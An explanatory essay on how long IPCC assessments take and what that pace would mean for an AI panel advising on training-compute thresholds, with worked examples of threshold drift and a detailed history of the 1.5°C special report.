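# IPCC report timelines and the pace at which AI compute thresholds would need revising

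## What is being compared, and why does timing matter?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Since 2023, several technology executives and policy researchers have proposed a similar panel to advise governments on the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Such a panel could review compute thresholds, which are rules that take effect when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train an AI model. Timing matters because the IPCC publishes its full assessments every five to seven years, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), whereas a compute threshold starts to become less effective within months, as developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

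### The IPCC and its member governments

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, whose representatives make the major decisions at a meeting called the Plenary. They decide by consensus, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes as reasoned agreement instead of a vote, so a single government that keeps objecting can hold up a decision. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw, though the IPCC still counted 195 member states in its reply. But E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that the US government has stopped funding the panel and has nominated no authors for its next reports.

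Hundreds of unpaid scientists, rather than governments, write the reports, and thousands more review the drafts. According to the IPCC's (2024) fact sheet *What is the IPCC?*, these authors assess what others have published rather than do new research for the panel, and they attach a defined degree of certainty to each finding. They may discuss what different policies would lead to but do not tell governments which one to choose.

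An assessment cycle is the period in which the panel produces one full set of reports. It runs from the election of the panel's officers to the synthesis report that draws the set together. In between, the panel produces three large volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. A special report, such as the one on 1.5°C of warming, covers one topic within a cycle but must still follow the panel's procedures. Under those procedures, which the IPCC (2013) last amended at a session in Batumi, a special report also begins with a scoping meeting and an outline that governments agree on. Experts then review a first draft, governments and experts review a second, and governments endorse the result.

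That endorsement takes two main forms, approval and acceptance. Approval applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Government delegates go through it line by line, with the scientists in the room, until they agree on the wording. Acceptance applies to the full report. Governments agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing each line. As the IPCC (2024) explains in *How does the IPCC approve reports?*, approval comes first, and chapter authors may then make substantive changes only to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary. If an AI panel worked the same way, every government present could negotiate a threshold proposed in the summary, line by line. The same threshold in a chapter would be accepted with the rest of the report and would carry less political weight.

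### Training compute and the limits built on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Most of these are floating-point operations, so the usual unit is the FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

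That last figure is the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Regulators use training compute as a proxy for risk because more compute has tended to mean a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely, but they are harder to run and mostly can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore defend compute as a first filter for picking out models that need closer inspection.

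A simple example shows the filter's weakness. Suppose regulators find that a model trained with 100 units of compute can give real help with a cyberattack, and they forbid training runs of 100 units or more. Suppose also that the limit stays at 100 while better training methods halve the compute needed for any given capability each year. Halving keeps the arithmetic easy and is not a measured rate.

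| Years since the finding | Compute needed for the original worrying capability | What a run just under the limit would have needed in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 800 |

After a year, a developer can train the model that worried the regulators with half the permitted compute. After three years, a developer who uses all the permitted compute can train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much, without breaking the rule or hiding anything.

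The algorithmic efficiency gain, *g*, is the yearly factor, here 2. The drift is the factor accumulated since regulators gathered their evidence, which is *g*^*t* after *t* years. To keep catching the same capability, a limit *T* has to fall to *T*/*g*^*t*. With a drift of 4, the equivalent of the EU's 10^25 FLOP limit would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table omits factors that could slow or speed up the pace at which a threshold needs to fall. Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper bound on that pace. The threshold could stay the same or rise if societies learn to defend themselves against a given capability, or if regulators discover that models they once feared are harmless. However, developers can improve a model after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Developers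 can also give a finished model more computation each time it answers a question, a practice called inference-time scaling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies this practice as a challenge to thresholds based on training compute, because they do not count the computation that produces the extra capability.

The argument also holds only if the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability, and a legislator might want something else. Heim and Koessler read the EU threshold as aimed at whichever models are the most advanced at any given time. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so on that reading the threshold should rise. The erosion in the table is a problem for limits tied to a particular danger. It is worst for an outright cap, which permits what it was meant to prevent once it becomes too loose, while a threshold used as a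 filter can be backed up by other tests.

### How often, and on how old a basis

Two delays determine how far out of date a threshold is. The revision interval is the time between one decision on the threshold and the next. The evidence lag is the time between the cut-off date for evidence and the decision based on it. The two are easy to confuse because frequent publication makes a body look up to date, even when its evidence is old.

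Suppose two hypothetical panels set limits under the same yearly halving. A quarterly panel sets a new limit every three months, but its review takes so long that the evidence is always two years old when it decides. Its limit is off by a factor of 4 when it takes effect and by about 4.8 just before the next one replaces it. A biennial panel sets a limit every two years, using evidence that is one month old. Its limit is off by a factor of 1.06 at first and by about 4.2 at the end. The quarterly panel's limit is less accurate on nearly every day of those two years, even though the panel revises it eight times as often.

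The drift just before a new decision is *g* raised to the power of the lag plus the interval, both in years. The average drift over the interval, taken on a logarithmic scale because drift multiplies over time, is *g* raised to the power of the lag plus *half* the interval. Cutting the evidence lag by one month therefore reduces average drift as much as cutting the revision interval by two months. This assumes that each panel sets its limit correctly for the evidence it has and makes no allowance for the progress it expects later. A panel that did forecast progress could do better, or worse if its forecast was poor.

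The IPCC has both delays. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* that each report in the current cycle would have a clear cut-off date for published work, and that work missing the cut-off could go into a later assessment. A paper published the day after a cut-off therefore waits a full revision interval plus the next report's evidence lag. The experiments behind it are older still, because IPCC authors work mainly from published literature.

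### Why anyone would copy the IPCC for AI

The idea gained prominent backers in the autumn of 2023, just before the first international summit on AI safety. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for an AI counterpart to the IPCC in an article that PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change* dates to 19 October. Suleyman's *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* lists basic questions they wanted answered, including which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. A week later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, whose signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief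 Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed an IPCC-like body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a research paper published that July, had already sketched a Commission on Frontier AI and taken the IPCC as one possible model, alongside the panels that assess biodiversity and the ozone layer.

The IPCC attracts people mostly because of the role it gives governments. Kari De Pryck, who studies the panel, writes in *Governmental Approval* that line-by-line approval makes member states active participants and "creates ownership" of the content. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next negotiation. A shared account of the facts would be useful for AI, since states disagree about how serious the risks are and few can test the leading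 models themselves.

The most detailed treatment of the question is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* by Pouget and Dennis (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the University of Oxford. According to the summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity, and that AI needs the same. They would involve policymakers, as the IPCC does, but they recommend several complementary reports with different contributors instead of one grand assessment, because states differ in their priorities and expertise. Their reason is political, but separate reports would also allow one to come out faster than another.

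The UN has since created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. The UN borrowed the idea of a standing scientific panel from the climate precedent, but it requires this panel to assess risks and opportunities every year rather than over a multi-year cycle. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls that annual task "monumental".

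Some critics reject the precedent altogether. In *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered Schmidt by pointing to widespread criticism of the IPCC's assessments and said that copying the IPCC would be a "historic mistake". A more troubling criticism comes from people who want AI risk assessed well. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure because so much money and national advantage depend on the technology.

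### The timing objection

A panel could be honest, well staffed and free of political pressure and still be too slow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. The UN scientific panel makes a similar point, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026): by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The same panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). A six-year assessment cycle would span ten to eighteen such doublings.

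The objection is stronger for compute thresholds than for temperature targets. Scientists may learn more about the effects of 1.5°C of warming between a report's outline and its approval, but 1.5°C remains the same amount of warming. The capability that 10^25 FLOP stands for, however, grows by some factor every year, so the error in a fixed threshold compounds. Under the illustrative annual halving, a limit based on five-year-old evidence is off by a factor of 32, and one based on seven-year-old evidence by a factor of 128.

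The IPCC cannot simply work faster, because much of its time goes to outside expert review and agreement among governments, which make its reports hard to dismiss. Requiring consensus also makes outdated numbers harder to revise, since a government that benefits from a loose limit can object to tightening it. The IPCC's members have struggled to agree even on a schedule. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that in December 2026 they again put off deciding when the three main volumes of the current cycle should appear. Skea was already answering the charge of slowness in an interview with Mivielle (2025), *'We are not in crisis'*, even though a few years' delay changes the meaning of a number far less in climate change than in AI compute.

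This is a strong argument against having governments agree on the threshold itself through an IPCC-style procedure. It is a weaker argument against the IPCC's actual division of labour, in which the panel assesses the evidence and others decide what to do. An AI panel could report on how training compute relates to capability, and a regulator could then adjust the threshold on its own schedule. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check it at least every couple of months. That would shorten the revision interval, but the evidence lag would remain if the regulator had to wait for the panel's findings. The length of that lag would depend on how the panel spent the years between outline and approval.

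## Why does an IPCC assessment take five to seven years?

In a paper prepared for governments in January 2024, an informal group estimated from earlier cycles that each of the IPCC's three main volumes takes about four years to produce (Carbon Brief, *IPCC*). Authors work on the volumes in parallel, so the group thought a full set, including the synthesis report, could appear in about four and a half years at best. The second and third cycles both took less time than that, so the figure reflects how the panel works now rather than a fixed minimum. Recent cycles have taken much longer because governments first spend a year or more deciding what they want, the volumes come out months apart, and the synthesis report has to wait for all three.

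### From scoping meeting to synthesis report

The panel has three working groups, each responsible for one main volume and led by its own elected Bureau. The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023, when governments met in Nairobi and elected the panel's officers. Six months later, governments chose which reports to produce.

Each report then needs a scoping meeting, where experts draft its outline. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's officers nominate participants, and the Bureau chooses among them. The meeting for the main volumes of the seventh cycle took place in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*.

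The draft outline goes to a Plenary, where governments decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. In Hangzhou in early 2025, they agreed on the outlines of all three volumes and opened author nominations, but did not set publication dates. The session ended more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline*. The cycle was by then about nineteen months old, and the panel had not yet picked authors for its main volumes.

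Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them. Under the IPCC's procedures, a chapter's authors should cover the range of scientific views and the regions of the world, with at least one and normally two or more from developing countries. The Bureau also has to aim for gender balance and mix newcomers with veterans. Choosing authors takes months. For the special report on cities, governments agreed on an outline in the summer of 2024, and Skea, in Business Standard, put the authors' first meeting about seven months later.

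Chapter teams plan the work and discuss problems at lead author meetings. Between meetings, they write around their regular jobs. They can use published research, as well as manuscripts not yet published if reviewers can read them.

Governments receive the first draft for information only while experts review it. They can comment on the second draft, which comes with the co-chairs' first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government should send one integrated set of comments, so its ministries have to settle any differences first. The authors revise again, and governments can comment on the summary in writing one last time before they meet.

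At that meeting the governments in the working group approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters. The full panel must then accept the summary. It can only record substantial disagreements, not change the text, because every government could have taken part in the earlier session.

The synthesis report comes last. The panel's chair leads a small writing team, which condenses the volumes and any special reports into a text of 30 to 50 pages and a summary of 5 to 10. Experts and governments review both at the same time. A Plenary approves the summary line by line and adopts the longer text section by section, roughly a page at a time. The procedures allow five to seven working days for this. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records that more than 650 people from 135 countries and 121 observer organisations registered for the session that finished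 the sixth cycle.

### How long each cycle has taken

The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and the months are simple subtraction.

| Cycle | Start | Synthesis report | Length of cycle (months) | Since previous synthesis report (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | 21 | – |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | 46 | 64 |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Sep 2001 | 48 | 69 |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2007 | 67 | 74 |
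| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Nov 2014 | 79 | 84 |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Mar 2023 | 89 | 100 |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | Late 2029 (planned) | About 76 | About 80 |

The usual figure of five to seven years is the gap between publications, shown in the last column. It fits every gap up to 2014, but the most recent one lasted more than eight years.

From the second cycle to the sixth, the length of a cycle nearly doubled, while the gap between synthesis reports rose by a little over half. The panel offset some of the extra time by starting new cycles sooner after the previous synthesis report. The third cycle began 21 months after the second synthesis report, while the seventh began only four months after the sixth. There is almost no room left to start sooner, so a longer cycle would lengthen the gap between reports by about as much.

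Carbon Brief's dates also show how long each part of the cycle took. The next table uses the date governments agreed on a timetable as a rough marker for the start of serious writing.

| Cycle | Start to agreed timetable (months) | Agreed timetable to first main volume (months) | First main volume to synthesis report (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Second | 16 | 28 | 2 |
| Third | 13 | 27 | 8 |
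| Fourth | 19 | 39 | 9 |
| Fifth | 18 | 47 | 14 |
| Sixth | 23 | 47 | 19 |

The sixth cycle took 43 months longer than the second. Preliminary work accounts for 7 of the extra months, writing and reviewing the first volume to appear for 19, and the period after that volume came out for 17. In the second cycle, the panel finished all three volumes and the synthesis report within about two months of one another in 1995. In the sixth, the volumes appeared in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022, and the synthesis report followed eleven months later.

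### Why the cycles grew

Part of the growth comes from the volume of material. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) recounts that in 2016 governments asked for three special reports in the sixth cycle and an update of the guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories, on top of the usual assessment. Carbon Brief puts each main volume at about 2,000 to 3,000 pages and each special report at 600 to 900. The three main volumes and three special reports therefore total about 7,800 to 11,700 pages, not counting the synthesis report or the inventory guidelines, and the same governments had to review all of this material.

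The January 2024 paper attributed the sixth cycle's "very high workload" to the unprecedented number of reports, a fast-growing literature and a significant rise in comments on the final draft, which goes to governments as they prepare to give their consent.

The panel's procedures have also grown longer, mostly after controversies. Leclerc's *Procedures* counts 12 points in the principles the panel adopted in 1991, while today's rules run to several dozen pages. The panel finished its first assessment in 1990, before it had adopted even those 12 points.

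In 1996 several American scientists accused lead authors of breaking the panel's procedures and undermining sceptical views, and pressure groups spread the accusation. The panel responded by creating review editors, who check that authors properly consider every substantive comment. It faced a worse controversy in 2009 and 2010, when critics seized on emails by climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, some of whom were IPCC authors, and accused the panel's chair of a conflict of interest. A gross error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers was also discovered in a report more than two years old. The panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to examine its procedures. The council's recommendations included a strict conflict-of-interest policy and full use of the review editors' authority.

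These safeguards take work. A chapter now normally has two to four review editors, and after a report is finished the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses. Because anyone may later read their replies, authors can't easily ignore a comment, and the work of responding grows with the number of comments. It is hard to say how many months this has added, because the literature was also growing over the same period.

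Leclerc argues that the panel strengthened its procedures because showing that its science was accurate would not have been enough. Investigators found some of the accusations baseless, but the panel couldn't ignore them once the media had reported them widely. An AI panel that started quick and informal would probably add steps in much the same way.

The pandemic explains only part of the growth. Carbon Brief notes that IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to both disruption from Covid-19 and the number of reports. For that reason, Luxembourg's delegates have argued that the fifth cycle is the fairer basis for comparison. The sixth cycle took ten months longer than the fifth, but about five of those extra months had accumulated before the pandemic, by the time governments agreed on a timetable in September 2017. Both cycles then took 47 months to get from that agreement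 to the first volume. The other five months were added after the sixth cycle's first volume came out in August 2021.

So the pandemic can account for about half of the difference between the two cycles, unless the authors would otherwise have worked faster than their predecessors. They might have, although they also had three special reports to write. Most of the lengthening since the third cycle had happened by 2014. Even if the pandemic caused all ten months of the difference, the sixth cycle would have taken 79 months without it, over two and a half years longer than the third.

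### Time for science, time for participation and consent

Reading the literature, writing chapters and answering expert reviewers would take a long time even if no government were involved. In the sixth cycle, this work took up most of the 47 months between the timetable and the first volume. That period also included the search for a balanced group of authors and two rounds of government comments, so the time can't be divided cleanly between scientific work and government consent. The 23 months before the timetable went mainly to getting governments to agree on the reports and their outlines, although scientists also did useful planning at scoping meetings.

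The line-by-line approval sessions are known for running through the night, but they last only days. Preparing for government consent and waiting for each report's turn take far longer. Under the IPCC's procedures, co-chairs should avoid or minimise overlap between government reviews of different reports, and between those reviews and the UN climate negotiations. This lets a small ministry review one long draft at a time, but it also spreads out the volumes, and the synthesis report has to wait for the last of them.

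A slower schedule also lets more scientists from poorer countries contribute. Some struggle to get time off for unpaid IPCC work or to publish their research soon enough for authors to use it, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Their participation can improve both the science and the panel's standing. A chapter on a region is likely to be better if people who know its local research help to write it, and the IPCC's procedures ask the panel to make every effort to recruit them.

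Not every delay over consent holds up the writing, either. Skea told Carbon Brief that authors had kept working in the seventh cycle without an agreed timetable, because governments were deciding one year at a time. In December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which according to Down To Earth allowed work on all the planned reports to go ahead without a timetable.

For an AI panel, it would matter a good deal when in the cycle the time was spent. Two years of negotiating an outline would lengthen the revision interval without making the evidence older, because authors could keep reading new research until the cut-off date. A month spent on government comments after the cut-off would add a month to both the revision interval and the evidence lag. The synthesis report has the longest evidence lag because it draws on reports that the panel has already finished. When it appeared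 in March 2023, the volume on physical science was 19 months old, and the research in that volume was older still. With the illustrative yearly halving, a compute threshold falls by a factor of three in 19 months.

### Why the panel kept the big assessment

In January 2024 governments had a chance to drop the traditional format. The informal group's paper offered them three programmes for the seventh cycle:

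- a "light" one, with the full assessment, one special report and one methodology report
- a "classical" one, with the full assessment and up to two of each
- a "special report gallery", which would replace the main volumes with about four special reports and a synthesis

The group also scored each option. The gallery option did well on participation, integration between the working groups and avoiding undue stress for authors. Its major weakness was coverage, since the group judged that a comprehensive assessment of the literature would be "highly constrained". The light option offered better coverage but too little time to engage under-represented communities.

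The "gallery" option had little support from the start. Of the panel's 195 members, 66 had sent in their views, and nearly all of those wanted the three main volumes. More than 375 delegates from 120 governments met in Istanbul, and the four-day meeting ran into a fifth day. They agreed on a programme between the "light" and "classical" options, with a full assessment, the already promised special report on cities, two methodology reports and a revision of technical guidelines from 1994. IPCC's *Scoping of the AR7* (2025) says that the synthesis report is to follow by late 2029, and that the work must be "inclusive in representation and literature assessment".

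Soon after his election, Skea had argued that special reports slowed the panel's core work. "Over my dead body will we see lots and lots of special reports," he said. He told Carbon Brief that most governments came to Istanbul wanting something useful for the global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in 2028. They could have ordered a second special report in time for it and let the main volumes come later, but most preferred to speed up the main volumes. Some had pushed for a special report on adaptation, but others replied that one of the main volumes would cover the subject.

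Several scientists thought this was a missed opportunity. Lisa Schipper, a geographer who helped to lead a chapter in the sixth cycle, said that a series of special reports would have assessed the science more regularly and given countries continuous input. Céline Guivarch, another author from that cycle, valued special reports because they are faster and cut across the working groups. Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, objected to the main volumes themselves. She thought two of the three would contain little new and would take up time that the best scientists could have spent on research. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who had co-chaired the physical science group, said that fewer special reports would leave more time for workshops, but that the panel also needed to prepare a different approach for its eighth cycle.

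The critics have a good case that an urgent topic shouldn't have to wait for three volumes on other subjects. But the gallery would have helped less than it might seem with a number that needs constant revision. The informal group estimated that one special report takes three to three and a half years. Four reports with staggered dates might give governments something new every year or so, but each would cover a different subject. If one of them dealt with compute thresholds, regulators would still get only one update per cycle, unless the panel returned to that subject repeatedly.

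Even a single-topic report can take years. Governments decided in April 2016 that the seventh cycle would include a special report on cities. They agreed on its outline in the summer of 2024 and expect to consider the finished report in March 2027, about two and a half years later. The 1.5°C report took about two years from outline to approval.

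## How was the 1.5°C report finished in about two years?

The IPCC approved the 1.5°C report just under two years after agreeing on its outline, but about 30 months after accepting the task and 34 months after governments requested it. Governments invited the IPCC to deliver the report in 2018 as part of the December 2015 decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. According to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, the panel accepted in April 2016 and agreed on an outline at a session that ended on 20 October 2016. It approved the report on 6 October 2018.

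The shortest of these timelines leaves out the ten months before governments agreed on an outline. A Plenary accepted the invitation after four months, and scoping took the next six. A steering committee sent out a questionnaire, and then, according to Krug's *Global warming of 1.5°C*, the panel's officers chose 86 participants from 589 nominees for a four-day meeting in Geneva. Governments agreed on the outline two months after that meeting. They took almost two years from the start of the cycle to agree on outlines for its three main volumes.

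### The 710-day plan

Governments adopted the outline and the timetable together in Bangkok in October 2016. The dates below come from that decision, the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C* (2016), and the day counts are calculated from those dates.

| Stage | Planned dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Finding authors, up to their first meeting | 21 Oct 2016 – 5 Mar 2017 | 136 |
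| First two author meetings and first draft | 6 Mar – 30 Jul 2017 | 147 |
| Expert review of the first draft | 31 Jul – 24 Sep 2017 | 56 |
| Redrafting, with a third author meeting | 25 Sep – 31 Dec 2017 | 98 |
| Expert and government review of the second draft | 1 Jan – 25 Feb 2018 | 56 |
| Redrafting, with a fourth author meeting | 26 Feb – 3 Jun 2018 | 98 |
| Government review of the summary | 4 Jun – 29 Jul 2018 | 56 |
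| Last revisions | 30 Jul – 23 Sep 2018 | 56 |
| Approval session | 24 – 30 Sep 2018 | 7 |
| Total | | 710 |

The three formal reviews add up to 168 days, a little under a quarter of the total time. Writing and revising took more than half, and finding authors took about a fifth. Without the reviews, the same plan would still have taken almost 18 months, or probably somewhat less, since authors spent much of the redrafting time answering reviewers.

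Authors had only seven weeks after their second meeting to finish the first draft, and another seven after their fourth meeting to finish the version that went to governments.

The panel kept closely to the plan. The second review started on 8 January 2018, a week late, but closed on the planned date, so the delay came out of the reviewers' time rather than the authors'. The IPCC later moved the approval session to 1–5 October, and it overran by a day. The report was finished six days after the last date in a plan that governments had adopted two years earlier.

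### Why the panel could move that fast

Governments set a deadline when they requested the report. They wanted it for a stocktaking discussion under the Paris Agreement, later named the Talanoa Dialogue, at the December 2018 climate summit. The report would have lost much of its purpose if it had missed the summit, so the panel could plan backwards from that date.

A political deadline doesn't always settle the schedule. In the current cycle, according to Down To Earth, many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three main volumes by 2028, in time for the next global stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those that resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. Governments have not agreed to meet the stocktake deadline. For the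 1.5°C report, they settled the delivery date when they accepted the invitation in 2016, before debate over the chapters began.

The question was also fairly narrow. The report had to assess what 1.5°C of warming would do, which emission paths would keep warming to that level, and how countries could respond while reducing poverty. This still involved all three working groups, which had never before produced a report together, but the report could leave out most of climate science. It could also build on the panel's previous full assessment, completed in 2014, as governments asked authors to concentrate on research published since then.

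Governments also planned a short report of up to 225 pages, with 185 for the five chapters. The panel exceeded that limit, and the special reports of that cycle ran to 600 pages or more by Carbon Brief's count. The planned length may have helped governments believe in the timetable, but it can't explain how authors met it.

Funding also helped. Hoesung Lee, then the panel's chair, said the IPCC had put 2 million US dollars into the report and that various countries had covered additional costs.

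The least expected help came from other researchers, because climate scientists had paid little attention to 1.5°C before the Paris summit. *Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston, 2018) describes governments' 2013–2015 review of the long-term temperature goal. When delegates pressed IPCC experts to compare 1.5°C with 2°C, the experts said they had too little evidence to do so. Many scientists saw the lower figure as a distraction from the discussion of 2°C, and the request for a whole report on it surprised them.

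Researchers then produced much of the missing evidence. In February 2017, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, one of the scientists leading the report, was already describing a "constant flow" of new publications (IPCC, *Experts for Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C selected*, 2017). Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, found that the response surprised even the authors, who had worried about having little to assess. In *Taking science by surprise*, Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) used interviews with authors to trace the report's origins. They argue that researchers who study the IPCC have focused on its influence over policy and written less about its role in organising research.

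The ten months between the invitation and the outline also gave researchers time to produce work for the report to assess. Researchers had until October 2017 to submit papers for the second draft. Those who started when the invitation came out had about 22 months to do the work and write it up, while those who waited for the outline had 12. A faster start would have brought the report forward but left it with less research to assess.

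An AI panel reviewing a compute threshold could have a question at least as narrow as the 1.5°C report's, and from its second report onwards it could build on earlier work. But it could not count on the same response from researchers. Climate scientists could run their existing models for a lower temperature, whereas the evidence on what a given amount of training compute can achieve depends partly on developers' own records.

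### Authors, comments and cut-off dates

The panel received more than 560 nominations for authors and review editors and chose 86 people from 39 countries. Just over half came from developing countries and economies in transition, and about a quarter were new to the IPCC. The panel looked for a balanced team even on a tight schedule, with six weeks for nominations and another seven for selection.

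By the end the team had grown to 91 people from 40 countries, and another 133 contributing authors had supplied material for particular parts. According to IISD (2018), the report cited over 6,000 references and received 42,001 comments from experts and governments. Some of those references were older work, so the total doesn't measure how much research the request prompted.

The review comments give the best idea of the workload. There were about 42,000, or roughly 460 for every member of the team. Governments sent roughly 3,600 of them in the final review of the summary, and the other 38,400 or so came from the first two reviews. The plan gave authors 196 days to redraft after those two reviews, so they had to deal with almost 200 comments a day, weekends included, while also rewriting their chapters. That was a heavy load, even though many comments must have been small or repetitive and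 not every author had to read every one.

Livingston reports that authors from different disciplines also found it hard to settle their differences, but thought the report was better once they had. Some questions, such as the ethics of the 1.5°C goal, could be discussed properly only with people from several fields.

The fixed timetable also set deadlines for evidence. Krug's schedule required papers to be submitted to a journal by October 2017 for the second draft and accepted by April 2018 for the final one. Governments approved the report about a year after the first deadline and six months after the second. Under the illustrative yearly halving used earlier, a compute threshold based on evidence of that age would be off by a factor of 1.4 to 2 on the day of the decision, and the rest of the 34-month wait would not add to that error.

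Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) attributes important gaps in the 1.5°C report to its timeline, for example on how much carbon land and oceans absorb. The panel could leave many of these gaps to two special reports due a year later, one on land and one on the oceans and frozen regions. When several countries asked for a mention of drought in one paragraph of the report's summary, an author explained that the team had not assessed changes in drought because there was so little research on the effect of a further half a degree of warming. More time might have filled that gap, but only if researchers had done the studies.

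### Six days in Incheon

More than 500 participants from over 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary. They argued first about the schedule, because delegates had received the latest version only the day before the meeting. Authors had revised it to take account of the 3,600 government comments. Saudi Arabia's delegate complained that his team had spent its time on the earlier draft, and Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India, Mali and Bolivia supported him. Delegates agreed to work from a version on screen that showed every change, with the authors explaining each one.

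The complaint was fair and followed directly from the compressed schedule. The authors used all eight weeks between the end of the last review and the planned session. A small delegation can't consult its ministries overnight about a text that its government will be asked to approve line by line.

Some of the line-by-line work made the text clearer. Kenya and Nicaragua pointed out that one sentence mentioned seasons that many countries don't have. Belgium and Norway wanted a definition of global warming, and the authors added a footnote. Other exchanges were slower. A paragraph on how warming had already affected extreme weather came up on Tuesday afternoon and was still in dispute on Wednesday afternoon. Saudi Arabia had wanted to delete it, partly because it relied mainly on one source.

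The hardest dispute was over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement, although the report existed because of it. Delegates argued through Friday night and late into Saturday morning. The co-chairs then turned to the rules for handling a lack of consensus, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their reservations recorded. Delegates finished 22 hours behind schedule, according to Bose (2018) in *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*.

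A slower report would probably not have been much easier to approve. Earth Negotiations Bulletin traced most of the tension to disputes left over from the climate negotiations and to how much more a 1.5°C limit would cost some countries than others. Low-lying islands saw the limit as a matter of survival, while oil exporters faced heavy losses of income, and another six months of drafting would not have changed either position.

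### Approved but not welcomed

The United States said at the close of the Incheon session that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Poland, governments had to decide how to refer to the report in their conclusions.

A body that advises them on science took up the question on 8 December. Small island states, the least developed countries, Norway, Canada and others wanted to "welcome" the report instead of merely "noting" it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018), and the United States repeated that it had not endorsed the report. The US State Department, quoted by McGrath (2018), said it would express appreciation to the scientists, but welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. Someone proposed welcoming "the effort of the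 IPCC experts". Many of the report's supporters thought this too weak, and the body postponed the matter to its next session.

Governments at the summit could not agree on what to say about the report's contents. According to a press report reposted by the blog Lethal Heating, their final text instead welcomed the report's "timely completion", thanked the scientists, and invited countries to use the information.

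Governments had been able to reach consensus in October because approving the summary, even line by line, did not commit them to act on it or even to praise it. Some of the most reluctant governments had already said so in Incheon. Similarly, if an AI panel's members approved a finding that a compute threshold had become too loose, a government could accept the finding and still refuse to support a tighter threshold.

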